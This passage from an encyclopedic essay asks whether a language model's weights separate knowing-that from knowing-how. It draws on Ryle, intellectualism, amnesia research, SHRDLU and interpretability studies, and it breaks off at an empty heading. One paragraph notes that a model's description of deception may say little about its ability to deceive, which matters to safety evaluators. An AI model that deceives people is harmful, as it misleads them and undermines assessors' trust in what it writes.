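# Whether neural network weights separate knowing that from knowing how

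## What the question asks

Knowing-that, or declarative knowledge, is knowledge of a fact that people normally express in a statement, such as that Turin is in Italy. People show knowing-how, or procedural knowledge, by doing something well, such as playing the piano, whether or not they can describe what they do. Unlike the fact about Turin, knowing how to play the piano can't be passed on in a sentence.

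The distinction between knowing that and knowing how is harder to draw for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Everything a model learned in training is stored in one large set of numbers, its weights, which it uses only to generate text. It states that Turin is in Italy by generating text, just as it writes a sonnet or fixes a program. It is therefore unclear whether a model knows facts in addition to having skills, or has only skills, one of which is stating facts.

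### The distinction in philosophy and psychology

The modern form of the distinction between knowing that and knowing how comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) noted that we speak of finding out how to prune trees and finding out that the Romans had a camp in a certain place, and of forgetting how to tie a reef-knot and forgetting that the German for "knife" is "Messer". But we do not speak of "believing how", and although we can ask for a person's grounds for accepting a proposition, it makes no sense to ask for the grounds of their skill at cards. Ryle also described a wit who makes good jokes and spots bad ones but cannot give a recipe when challenged.

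Ryle called a performance intelligent only if the performer applies standards to it, catching lapses and improving on successes. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a drilled circus seal performs flawlessly, but neither does this. Experiments on language models usually measure only whether the model performs well.

Ryle argued against the view that intelligent action always follows from first considering some true proposition, which he thought led to an infinite regress. Philosophers who now defend a relative of that view, called intellectualists, hold that knowing how to do something consists in knowing, of some way, that it is a way to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a standard counterexample. A learner watches a swimmer and believes an instructor who says the learner could swim that way too, but would still drown in the pool. Many intellectualists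 reply that the learner must grasp the fact in a distinctively practical way. Critics suspect that this reply relies on the know-how it is supposed to explain. The same entry also separates knowing how to perform a task from knowing how to explain it, a difference that matters a great deal for systems that perform only in words.

Psychologists adopted the distinction and turned it into a claim about memory. According to *The Role of the Thalamus in Declarative and Procedural Linguistic Memory Processes*, "declarative" came to cover general knowledge and memory for events. "Procedural" at first covered skills, conditioning and priming (the effect of a recent encounter on a later response), but later narrowed to habits and skills, and "nondeclarative" became the wider label. *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (2015) attributes the different kinds of memory to different brain systems.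 Much of the evidence comes from patients with amnesia who learn new skills but forget the lessons.

*Stress Effects on Multiple Memory System Interactions* describes a further contrast between declarative and nondeclarative memory. Declarative memories represent the world, so they can be true or false, and they can guide behaviour in many different situations. Nondeclarative learning modifies a specialised performance system, which becomes active again in situations like the one where the learning took place. If that is right, someone who really knows a fact should be able to use it for more than one purpose, which gives a way to test whether they know it.

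The psychologist John Anderson's 1983 theory, ACT*, offered a more computational version of the distinction. As *InvestPhilBench* (2026) summarises it, declarative knowledge consists of stored propositions, and procedural knowledge consists of "production rules" that each pair a condition with an action. Practice compiles declarative knowledge into these rules. A learner driver might start from the sentence "press the clutch before changing gear" and eventually press it at the right moment automatically.

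Some researchers have applied these definitions directly to language models. *Meta-Cognitive Analysis* (2024) reports tests of 32 models on 13 datasets, in which the prompt included declarative hints, procedural hints or both after the question. Declarative hints helped more in most tasks. But even a procedural hint is a sentence that the model reads, so the result is evidence about which sentences help a model, not about how its weights store what it has already learned. Understanding that storage requires some knowledge of how a neural network works.

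### What is inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is called next-token prediction. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, often billions of them, so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually follow in its training text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on less material, for example to teach it new facts or a new way of answering.

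The weights stay fixed while the model runs. What changes from one prompt to the next are the activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way from input to output. It computes them in a stack of layers. In the usual design, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain, attention components move information between token positions and other components, called MLPs, process it within each position. Each token position carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In a simplified form,

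$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l,$$

where $h_l$ is the residual stream on entering layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the attention and MLP components of that layer contribute. A piece of information that an early layer writes into the stream is in principle available to all later ones. Whether they make anything of it depends on their weights.

Older "expert systems" such as Cyc stored explicit statements that programmers gave them, and retrieved the relevant one when a question came in. A neural network has no such list of sentences to look up. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, points out that the network's weights determine how it processes an input, and that single weights do not generally correspond to single rules. So researchers cannot settle what a model knows by reading its weights line by line, and they use indirect tools instead.

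A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information out of a model's activations. For example, a probe might learn to identify the US state from the activations at the word "Dallas". Its success shows that the information is present, though the model may never use it. Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect the output. The researcher runs the model on a sentence about Chicago, saves some of the activations, and copies them into the same place in a run about Dallas. If the answer changes from "Texas" to "Illinois", the copied activations caused the change. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the researcher adds to the residual stream to push the output in some direction, such as towards French or flattery. Researchers use these tools to try to identify circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable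 computation. The tools are far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### An example: Dallas and Austin

A model might complete "Dallas is in the state of…" with "Texas" and "The capital of the state containing Dallas is…" with "Austin". The first prompt calls for reporting, which means stating a fact on request. The second calls for using, which means letting the fact shape some other output, whether an inference, a choice or an action. The word "Texas" doesn't appear in the second prompt or its answer, although the obvious way to get from Dallas to Austin is to identify the state as Texas first.

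The two cases differ in how the model has to use the fact about Dallas, not in whether it talks or acts, since both outputs are a single word. A model could fail to answer "Austin" only because it lacks a different fact, that Austin is the capital of Texas. It could also answer correctly without using the fact about Dallas, because it might have seen Dallas and Austin together so often that it links them directly. Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku almost the same prompt and found both a route through "Texas" and a shortcut of this kind operating at the same time.

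A model can report a fact it has only just learned and still usually fail to use it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six small open models on biomedical and academic facts that the models did not know beforehand. They then asked for the facts directly and also asked chained questions, like the one about the capital, in which one new fact supplies the link to another. After training on the biomedical facts, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 99.6% of the direct questions correctly but only 12.4% of the chained ones. Because the fine-tuning had supplied both facts, a missing second fact cannot easily explain the failures.

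### Three things a "split" could mean

We could describe that result as a split between knowing a fact and knowing what to do with it, but "split" could mean at least three things here, and much of the disagreement about language models comes from confusing them. The word "know" is also disputed. Philosophers and computer scientists surveyed for *Defining Knowledge* (2024) disagreed about when a model can be said to know something, apparently because they held slightly different definitions. Asking about a split at least lets us say what evidence would count.

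The separation might be one of **storage**, with facts and skills kept in different places or in different formats. The idea of different formats predates language models. The psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner, whom the blog post *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012) quotes at length, illustrated it with the knowledge that all men are mortal. A programmer can store this as a general declaration, which the system consults whenever it learns of a new human, or as a specialised procedure, which records that a human is mortal whenever one comes up. Both versions yield the same conclusions about Socrates, but only the first contains the general statement. The philosopher Jason Stanley reads such cases as showing two ways of deriving knowledge rather than two kinds of knowledge, a reading the post disputes.

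There might be a **pathway split**, in which reporting knowledge and using it run on different causal pathways, whatever the format of the knowledge. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the failure of chained questions to such a split. Fine-tuning stores a new fact as an answer to be said, but the later step of a chained question needs it as an entity to reason about. Dai and colleagues found something similar by patching. They copied the model's own internal state for the entity in the question from one layer to another, which adds no new information, and Qwen-2.5-7B's score on the chained questions rose from 12.4% to 50.4%. The higher figure is an upper bound, since it comes from the most effective choice of layer, but it suggests that the model already contained much of what it needed, outside the pathway that the chained question used.

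The split might be **descriptive**, meaning that "knowing that" and "knowing how" are useful ways of describing the whole system but don't name parts of it. Julia Tanney reads Ryle similarly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. On her reading, Ryle used the two phrases in a technical sense to rebut a particular theory of intelligence, and they do not refer to two inner states. She gives the example of a puppy that has learned to sit on command. We can say that he knows how to sit when told or that he knows that he should, but in that context the two sentences mean the same thing, and nobody would conclude from them that he has two stores of knowledge.

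A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others, as three imaginary systems show. The first is an ordinary computer program with a table of cities and states, a table of capitals, and separate code for answering questions. It has a storage split because its facts are in the tables and its skills are in the code. But it has no separate pathway for reporting the fact, since both of the Dallas questions begin with the same lookup, and deleting the row for Dallas ruins both answers.

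Suppose a network has learned two unconnected habits, one leading from the question about the state to "Texas" and the other from the question about the capital straight to "Austin". The habits are of the same kind and may even occupy the same layers, so the network does not store facts and skills separately. But the pathways are separate, since damage to one habit could leave the other intact. Both answers are right, so someone who saw only the outputs would have no reason to say the network has two kinds of knowledge.

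A third system has a single internal state for "Texas" that feeds both answers, but it is bad at capitals. It always says that Dallas is in Texas and usually gets the state's capital wrong. An observer could accurately and usefully say that the system can state the fact but cannot use it to answer the question about the capital, even though the system has no internal division between reporting the fact and using it. So a gap in behaviour, however large, does not by itself establish a pathway split.

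The same problem arises in the debate about human memory. Some philosophers argue that know-how cannot be a kind of factual knowledge because the brain keeps declarative and procedural memory separate. Stanley replied that procedural memory might itself hold propositions about ways of performing actions. Schwartz and Drayson, in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*, object that this shows at most that procedural memory could be propositional, not that it is. Either way, it takes further argument to get from two separate memory systems to Ryle's two kinds of knowledge.

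### Why it matters, and the main positions

People who assess the safety of AI systems often rely on what a model writes. Suppose a model accurately describes how swindlers win a victim's trust, tell a consistent false story and notice suspicion. This description is fair evidence that the model could deceive someone if describing deception and practising it draw on the same internal state, but much weaker evidence if they run on separate pathways. A model that describes deception poorly might still be good at it, like Ryle's wit, who makes good jokes but cannot state the rules for making them.

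A language model can describe a correct strategy and still fail to carry it out. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), a small experiment, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini problems about competition between sellers in a spatial market. Under standard conditions, the model described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but never carried one out. Across all 135 judgments, it turned a description into correct action once. It is unclear how far this result generalizes, because GPT-4.1-mini is a weak model that seldom understood the problem, and GPT-5-mini did better, reaching 25.9% on both measures in one condition.

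Four positions on the question recur. On the skill-only view, stating a fact is one more generation skill, so a model's weights contain only know-how. On the functional-split view, reporting a fact and using it are both procedures, but they can be separate functions inside the model. On the shared-state view, a model knows a fact when one internal state causes many performances that depend on that fact. On the many-mechanisms view, outputs come from many partly overlapping mechanisms, so neither "knowing that" nor "knowing how" fits well. Some of these views are compatible. Someone who denies that weights store facts in a separate format can still think that reporting and using a fact are separate functions, and so could hold both the skill-only and functional-split views.

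## The case that stating a fact is one more skill

Researchers often write as if a language model held two kinds of knowledge. *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, for example, treats it as already confirmed that large language models have both declarative and procedural knowledge. Supporters of the skill-only view think this is a mistake, because a model contains nothing for the word "declarative" to pick out. Their argument goes like this:

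1. A model's weights only fix, for any text that comes in, how probable each possible next token is.
2. A fact that the model has learned shows itself only when some prompt makes the model generate it, or generate something that depends on it.
3. Generating the fact is a procedure, and the model learned it in the same way as it learned to rhyme or to close a bracket.
4. So "declarative knowledge" is a name for a family of skills, namely those of producing true sentences when a prompt calls for them.

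Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the continuation $y$ after the prompt $x$. On the skill-only view, the model knows that Dallas is in Texas if $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is high for every pair $(x, y)$ in some set $D$, which might include the prompt "Dallas is in the state of" with the continuation "Texas". Knowing the fact is a narrow skill if $D$ contains only pairs that state the fact directly, and a much broader one if $D$ also contains pairs like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "Austin". The argument doesn't determine how large $D$ should be.

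People draw a weaker and a stronger conclusion from these premises. The weaker one is that a model has no separate place or format for storing facts. The stronger one is that no distinction between knowing-that and knowing-how remains at all. One can accept the weaker conclusion and reject the stronger. Someone might store French and Spanish in the same way and in the same part of the brain, and still speak one fluently and the other badly.

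The premises may not establish even the weak conclusion. A program that looks up cities in a table also turns text into outputs and shows its facts only when asked a question, yet it stores those facts separately from its code. The premises about next-token probabilities and prompts therefore cannot rule out separate storage, so the argument depends on the premise about learning. That premise is true in the sense that training uses the same algorithm throughout. But one process can build very different structures, as evolution built both livers and eyes. Researchers have to look inside models to find out whether training has done something similar.

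The premises also seem to apply to people. The only thing others can observe a person do with their brain is move muscles, including those of the mouth and hand. A person's knowledge that Turin is in Italy shows only in such movements, which they learned to make. By the same reasoning, people have only skills and no factual knowledge. Many philosophers would take this conclusion as a sign that the argument is flawed, but a few accept it.

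### Practicalism

Some philosophers hold that all knowledge of truths is a kind of know-how, a position called practicalism or radical anti-intellectualism. In an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on knowledge-how, Jeremy Fantl notes that the position has had few adherents. He lists John Hartland-Swann and Jane Roland in the 1950s and, more recently, Stephen Hetherington.

Suppose someone asks whether you know that 58 + 68 = 126. You do a quick calculation, accept the result and say "126". Hetherington discusses this example in *Knowledge as Potential for Action* (2017). If you look inward as you do this, you notice the calculating, the accepting and the saying, but no lasting belief behind them. Hetherington compares this with Hume's search for the self. Hume found only passing perceptions and concluded that a person is a bundle of them. Hetherington similarly suggests that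 your knowing that 58 + 68 = 126 is nothing more than a bundle of abilities to calculate, accept and assert.

Introspection is a poor guide here because it can't reach much of what the brain stores. Hetherington therefore offers the bundle as a hypothesis and tries to show how much it can explain. It explains why people still know things when they are asleep, because they keep abilities they aren't using. It also covers things a person never consciously noted. Someone who looks at a barn without thinking about its roof still knows the roof is red if they could picture or describe the colour when asked. By this standard, a language model that nobody is running could have knowledge too.

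Hetherington distinguishes knowing a sum from knowing how to ride a bicycle by what the abilities involved are for. Knowing the sum is a set of abilities that each aim at conveying a truth, whereas probably none of the abilities involved in cycling has that aim. So even the best-known defender of practicalism keeps a distinction between knowing-that and other know-how. This test is awkward to apply to language models because next-token prediction rewards probable continuations, whether or not they are true, although later training may reward true answers more directly.

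In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) take a position close to practicalism about language models. They credit models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by the ability to perform tasks. They suggest that next-token prediction could produce this knowledge because text contains many unstated tasks. A paragraph that begins "In summary" calls for a summary, and a sentence next to its French equivalent calls for a translation. A model predicts better if it infers the task and conditions its predictions on it.

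But Yildirim and Paul do not think that all knowledge is instrumental. They contrast instrumental knowledge with "worldly" knowledge, for which people draw on a mental model of how objects, places and other people behave. They see machine translation as a plausible case of skill with little worldly knowledge. They leave open how much worldly knowledge a language model has picked up, a question that someone who fully held the skill-only view would not need to ask.

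### Ryle's regress and the replies to it

Hetherington relies on Ryle's regress argument against the intellectualists. In his lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim that comes to mind. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. Even if the opponent recalled the right maxim at the right moment, as an intellectualist might require, the opponent might not see that it was the right one or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to apply the others would raise the same difficulty.

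The current entry on knowledge-how in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this line of thought into a precise argument with three assumptions:

- Whoever performs an action uses their knowledge of how to perform it.
- Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some proposition.
- To use their knowledge of a proposition, a person must contemplate that proposition.

Suppose someone ties a knot. They use their knowledge of how to tie it, which consists in knowing some proposition, so they have to contemplate that proposition. Contemplating is also an action, so they have to know how to contemplate the proposition. That knowledge consists in knowing another proposition, which they also have to contemplate. The series never ends, so nobody could tie a knot. Since people do tie knots, at least one of the assumptions must be false. On the usual reading, Ryle rejected the assumption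 that know-how consists in knowing a proposition.

Intellectualists reject the other assumptions behind the regress. Carl Ginet pointed out that people leave a room by turning the knob and pushing the door automatically, using their knowledge that this opens the door without stopping to formulate it. Other intellectualists accept that actions use know-how only when they are intentional. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how, but a clumsy person who trips does not. If someone can contemplate a proposition without intending to, the contemplation needs no know-how of its own and the regress stops.

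One can rebuild the regress without mentioning contemplation. Suppose only that a person who uses a fact must know how to use it. If that know-how is knowledge of another fact, the person must also know how to use that second fact, and so on. Intellectualists reply that using a fact may be more like a reflex than an action. They also point out that Ryle faces the same problem, since if applying a fact takes know-how, applying know-how would seem to take further know-how.

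A more recent version begins from performances that are intelligent without being intentional, such as remembering to check a car's blind spot when reversing. If applying the right fact is an intelligent performance of this kind, it seems to need know-how, and the regress starts again. Intellectualists reply that a performance can manifest know-how either by being guided by it or only by being evidence of it, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age but are not guided by it. The regress continues only if know-how guides the performance at every step.

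Julia Tanney, in her supplement on Ryle for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects to this way of stopping the regress. Intellectualists introduced an inner grasp of propositions to explain why some acts are intelligent. If an unintelligent mechanism then triggers this inner state at the right moment, the success is no better explained than before, and it is unclear why anyone needed to posit the state. This is a serious objection to intellectualism as a theory of what intelligence is. It has less force against an engineer who has found an internal state in a network and shown by patching that it affects the output, because the engineer did not posit the state to explain intelligence in general.

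Ryle also borrowed a regress about inference from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and recites it alongside the premises, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher then adds that if the premises and the extra proposition are all true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts that too, and it does not help. Ryle concluded that to know a rule of inference is to be able to make the inference, and that no additional truth can replace this ability.

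Jason Stanley replies that the pupil has not understood the premises, because someone who accepts "p" and "if p then q" but has no inclination to accept "q" does not grasp what "if" means. This reply depends on the disputed theory that understanding a word involves being disposed to make certain inferences with it. It also seems to concede a good deal to Ryle, since it makes an inferential disposition part of understanding a fact. Intellectualists can say instead that the pupil knows the rule but does not represent it in a practical way, which brings back the worry that practical representation is just know-how.

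Carroll's puzzle applies to language models almost unchanged. A user can put a rule of inference in the prompt, followed by a rule about how to apply it, but at some point the model has to produce the conclusion without reading another instruction. A language model therefore cannot consist only of stored facts. But neither regress establishes that the model has no facts over and above its skills, which is what the skill-only view requires. At most, the regresses show that some know-how does not rest on knowing-that.

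Ryle went on to argue that knowing-that presupposes knowing-how, because it takes skill both to discover a truth and to keep knowing it. Suppose I once worked out the distance between Oxford and Henley and can still recite it as part of a list. If you tell me how far Nettlebed is from Henley, and I can't tell you how far Nettlebed is from Oxford, you might say that I no longer know the distance between Oxford and Henley. Ryle called being able to recite a fact without being able to use it "museum-possession" of knowledge, and being able to use it "workshop-possession".

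This example helps the skill-only view only partly. It supports the idea that knowing a fact involves skill, but the skill that matters to Ryle is using the fact, and reciting it is not enough. If stating a fact is one more skill, a model could have that skill and still not know the fact by Ryle's standard.

### The same argument in artificial intelligence

In the 1970s, AI researchers faced a practical version of this question when deciding how to store knowledge in their programs. The University at Buffalo's *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* begins with Ryle's lecture and continues with a 1975 paper by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, "Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy". Winograd described two camps. As *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* summarises them, proceduralists believed that all human knowledge is fundamentally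 procedural and has no propositional content, while declarativists believed that it all ultimately consists of statements of fact.

A programmer who builds knowledge into the procedure for a particular task usually gets a program that does the task efficiently, but storing the knowledge as a separate statement lets many programs use it, including some that nobody had thought of at the time.

Winograd's earlier program SHRDLU, which conversed with a user about toy blocks, had both kinds of knowledge. Its database listed simple facts, such as that a certain block was red and supported a certain pyramid. Its concept of clearing off an object was a procedure that checked whether anything rested on the object, removed whatever it found, repeated this until nothing was left, and then recorded that the object was clear. When a user typed statements about which blocks they owned, SHRDLU created new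 procedures for working out whether the user owned a given thing, so an ordinary statement of fact became something like a skill. But when the user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, the program used that one definition both to check whether there were any steeples and to build one, which is the kind of flexibility declarativists wanted.

At MIT, Goldstein and Papert took a broadly procedural view in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*. They held that intelligence rests on the ability to use large amounts of diverse knowledge in procedural ways, not on a few general principles. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, wanted larger "chunks" of knowledge, which he called frames, with more closely connected factual and procedural contents. Winograd's paper explored whether frames could combine the advantages of the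 two approaches.

In a conventional computer, the difference between a fact and a procedure is partly a matter of perspective. Both are stored text, and neither does anything until a procedure reads the fact or the machine runs the procedure. The difference between SHRDLU's definition of a steeple and its procedure for clearing a block is how many other parts of the program can use each one. This is a difference of degree, and it could exist in a system that has no list of sentences.

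The connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, gave up the programmer's choice between the two formats. David Rumelhart, James McClelland and others held that a network's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between its units. Those connections also do the processing, so the network has no separate store of knowledge to consult. A language model's weights are connection strengths of this kind, which makes the connectionist claim a direct ancestor of the skill-only view. Budding agrees that connectionist systems have no explicit knowledge, but proposes that they might have tacit knowledge, which would be made up of meaningful structures inside the network that explain its behaviour. On that proposal, a network that stores no sentences might still know some facts.

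Some critics of traditional AI went further and denied that human memory is a storehouse at all (Clancey, 1992, *Representations of Knowing*). If that is right, it counts against stored procedures as much as stored facts, so a supporter of the skill-only view cannot use it to reject only the facts.

### Showing a fact and having it

The most doubtful step in the skill-only argument is inferring that a fact is a procedure because it shows itself only through a procedure. The temperature of a gas shows itself only through its effects, such as those on thermometers and skin, but it isn't any of those effects. A review of Hetherington's book *How to Know* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar objection to practicalism, that even if everyone who knows a fact has certain abilities as a result, their knowledge need not be those abilities.

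Someone who knows a fact can usually believe it, assert it, remember it, explain it and answer questions about it. Most philosophers single out belief and say that knowledge is a kind of belief. Hetherington defends his view mainly by challenging them to explain why they choose belief over the others. The reviewer answers that there are clear cases of people knowing something without asserting it or acting on it, but no clear cases of people knowing something without believing it.

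Hetherington thinks someone can know a fact without believing it. In one case he discusses, Kate has studied for an exam, panics when the teacher says that time is nearly up, and writes the correct year of Elizabeth I's death without any confidence in it. A significant proportion of people surveyed said that Kate knew the answer but did not believe it. Hetherington agrees, and treats belief as one more ability, which would let Kate do more with what she already knows. The reviewer suspects that people like Kate either believe the answer weakly or do not know it.

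Even if Hetherington is right about Kate, knowledge could be what Timothy Williamson takes it to be, a basic mental state that is not a kind of belief. As Fantl points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a state could explain all the abilities on Hetherington's list without being an ability itself.

Philosophers have to argue about this largely through imagined cases. Researchers can look for the state directly in a language model, which casts doubt on the premise that a fact can be detected only in what the model generates. Yildirim and Paul describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, giving it only sequences of moves. The researchers could read the state of every square on the board from the model's activations, and when they altered this internal board, the model's predictions changed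 to match. The model could not describe the board because it could generate only moves.

A supporter of the skill-only view can say that the internal board is part of the skill of predicting moves. This is a fair reply, but it weakens the view, because the skill now includes a representation of the state of the game that can be wrong and that affects many different predictions. Such a representation is a large part of what people meant by declarative knowledge.

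It is uncertain how far the Othello result applies to models that learn from ordinary text. The game is tiny, the training set held more than a million examples, and each square had its own token. Yildirim and Paul report much weaker results for colour words, where one study found a correlation of only about 0.2 between how similar colours are in language models and how similar they look to people. But the Othello model learned by next-token prediction alone, so learning everything this way does not show that a model contains only separate habits of response.

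### Which explains which?

Practicalism may also get the order of explanation backwards. If someone asks how you were able to pick the right answer, you would naturally say that you knew it was right. On this explanation, your earlier experiences gave you the knowledge, and the knowledge gave you the ability. On Hetherington's account, your experiences gave you the ability, and you count as knowing because you have it.

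Hetherington replies that this objection assumes what he denies, that the knowledge is separate from the ability and so can explain it. He takes Ryle to have shown that an intelligent action need not be guided by separate factual knowledge. Answering "126" is an intelligent action, so it does not need such guidance either. We can still say that knowledge accompanies the answer if we accept that this knowledge is the know-how the answer expresses.

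This reply is no stronger than the regress argument, which Hetherington says he accepts for argument's sake. The choice of example also helps it, because people can work out that 58 + 68 = 126, and a general skill at addition explains how they do so. But general skills are not enough to work out that Elizabeth I died in 1603 or that Dallas is in Texas. Anyone who reliably answers questions about these facts must have retained something specific to each one, and it is hard to see why that would not help explain the answer.

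Hetherington can accept that people retain something specific, because he says that knowing is a potential for certain actions, "however this is realised or grounded". A person's knowledge of the date could be a set of abilities even if those abilities depended on a record of the date in a particular part of the brain, and the same would be true of a network. Practicalism is therefore compatible with a separate store for facts, so it does not support the weak conclusion that models lack one. It does not support the strong conclusion either, because Hetherington also distinguishes knowledge of truths from other know-how.

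### If everything is a skill

If every kind of knowledge is a skill, the word "skill" may no longer tell us anything. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example that people can digest food but do not know how to digest it. Know-how requires more than a body that reliably produces some result. It is not obvious that a language model producing "Texas" is more like someone playing chess than like someone digesting food. To count as know-how by Ryle's own standard, producing the word would have to involve something like applying criteria and correcting mistakes.

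Supporters of the skill-only view can avoid this problem by using "skill" in a thin sense, to mean any learned, reliable way of producing suitable outputs. The claim that a model contains only skills then still rules out a store of statements that separate procedures consult, like SHRDLU's database. But it does not help to distinguish one thing that a model does from another. We would still want to know whether answering a direct question about Dallas is the same skill as using that answer to find a capital.

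The view becomes more informative if it also borrows the ordinary idea that people get better at the skills they practise and not necessarily at anything else. Most people who can recite the alphabet fluently struggle to recite it backwards. If stating a fact is similar, a model's knowledge should be tied to the form in which it was trained on the fact. Training on one sort of pair in $D$ should raise $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for pairs of that sort and leave it unchanged for many others. If the model instead stored the fact somewhere that all its procedures could access, the probabilities should rise together across most of $D$.

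Several findings fit the prediction. Models that learn a fact in one direction often cannot state it in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse. The gap that Dai and colleagues found between direct and chained questions fits it too. A small test by Yildirim and Paul suggests that even a change of wording can matter. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it answered eight times out of ten that balancing the cube on the sphere is easier. These were only two prompts to a model from 2023, so they illustrate the prediction more than they test it.

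Other findings fit the skill-only view less well. Yildirim and Paul also cite a study by Patel and Pavlick, who gave language models a few examples of colours from a single hue, such as red. The models then did better than chance on the rest of the colour space. A defender of the skill-only view could say that the models had learned a broad skill from their original training. But if defenders assume a skill as narrow or as broad as each result requires, the view no longer predicts anything.

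For a fair test, researchers need to know in advance which forms of a fact a model has practised. That is almost impossible for a fact like the location of Dallas, because the training text probably contains it in very many forms. It is much easier when researchers introduce a new fact by fine-tuning, since they can present it in one form and test it in another. The experiment by Dai and colleagues meets this condition better than the others. The skill-only view predicts the low score on chained questions, but not the partial recovery after patching. If the model had learned only a habit of answering direct questions, copying its own activations between layers should have made little difference.

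A supporter of the skill-only view can accept this result by saying that one skill may draw on something that another fails to use. But then reporting a fact and using it are different skills, and a model can have one without the other.

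## The case that reporting and using are separate functions

Supporters of the functional-split view accept that reporting a fact and using it are both procedures. But walking and swallowing both use muscles, and a stroke can take away one and leave the other. Supporters ask whether, in the same way, damage to a model can ruin either reporting or using a fact and spare the other, whether training can improve only one, and whether some prompts can trigger only one. If so, calling both of them text generation is true but unhelpful.

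The imaginary network with two unconnected habits, one for "Texas" and one for "Austin", would have separate functions in this sense. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) makes the strong claim that language models explain procedures and carry them out along separate pathways. Part of the evidence, though, is a type of plot that can miss much of a network's structure.

### Measuring a split

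Suppose researchers pick some facts that a model knows and write two sets of prompts. The prompts in set $R$ ask for the facts directly. Those in set $U$ have answers that depend on the facts but do not state them, like the question about the capital. The researchers measure the model's accuracy on each set before and after an intervention, for example deleting some components, overwriting some activations or training the model further. Let $L_R(A)$ be the loss of accuracy on $R$, in percentage points, from intervention $A$, and let $L_U(A)$ be the loss on $U$. The loss is negative if accuracy rises.

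These figures are invented:

| | Accuracy on $R$ (reporting) | Accuracy on $U$ (using) |
|---|---|---|
| Before intervention | 90% | 80% |
| After intervention $A$ | 30% | 75% |
| After intervention $B$ | 85% | 25% |

Intervention $A$ costs 60 points on reporting and only 5 on using, while $B$ costs 5 points on reporting and 55 on using. This is a double dissociation, a pair of findings in which one intervention harms the first task but spares the second, and another does the reverse. One way to measure its size is

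$$d = \min\{\,L_R(A) - L_R(B),\; L_U(B) - L_U(A)\,\}.$$

Here $d$ is 50 points, the smaller of 55 and 50. It can be high only if $A$ harms reporting much more than $B$ does and $B$ harms using much more than $A$ does. As a working definition, reporting and using are separate functions to the degree that researchers can find interventions that make $d$ high. If $d$ is zero or negative, that pair of interventions provides no evidence that the functions are separate, although another pair might.

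The result depends on which prompts are in $U$. If they are all about state capitals, the researchers would need to check that intervention $B$ had not simply erased the capitals from the model.

### The patient H.M.

This way of reasoning comes from the study of brain damage. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed both hippocampi and much of the surrounding tissue from the brain of Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy whom researchers called H.M. De Brigard recounts in *Know-how, intellectualism, and memory systems* (2019) that H.M. could not remember events that happened after the operation, though his language and reasoning seemed intact and his measured IQ rose slightly. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he did not remember having done the task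 on earlier days.

In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that eight other amnesic patients could also learn new skills, whether their amnesia came from an injury, alcohol or electroconvulsive therapy. They compared the pattern to the distinction between "knowing how" and "knowing that", which they noted was also discussed in artificial intelligence. They concluded that such a distinction is "honored by the nervous system".

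H.M. lost memory for facts and events but kept the ability to learn skills, which is half of a double dissociation. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages a different part of the brain, provide the other half. De Brigard describes a 1996 study in which patients had to learn to predict the weather from partly reliable cues. Amnesic patients learned to do this, but Parkinson's patients never mastered it. In a recognition test, the Parkinson's patients did as well as healthy people, while the amnesic patients did very badly.

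The skills in these studies don't have to involve movement. *Structure and function of declarative and nondeclarative memory systems* (Squire and Zola, 1996) includes artificial grammar learning, in which people learn to recognise strings of letters that follow hidden rules. This task is much closer to what a language model does than tracing a star is.

But none of these patients shows a split between reporting and using. H.M. lost most of his ability both to state new facts and to use them, but he could still improve with practice. His case is evidence that one brain can contain separable kinds of learning. We need separate evidence to determine whether reporting and using are separable in a language model.

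### The argument from cognitive science

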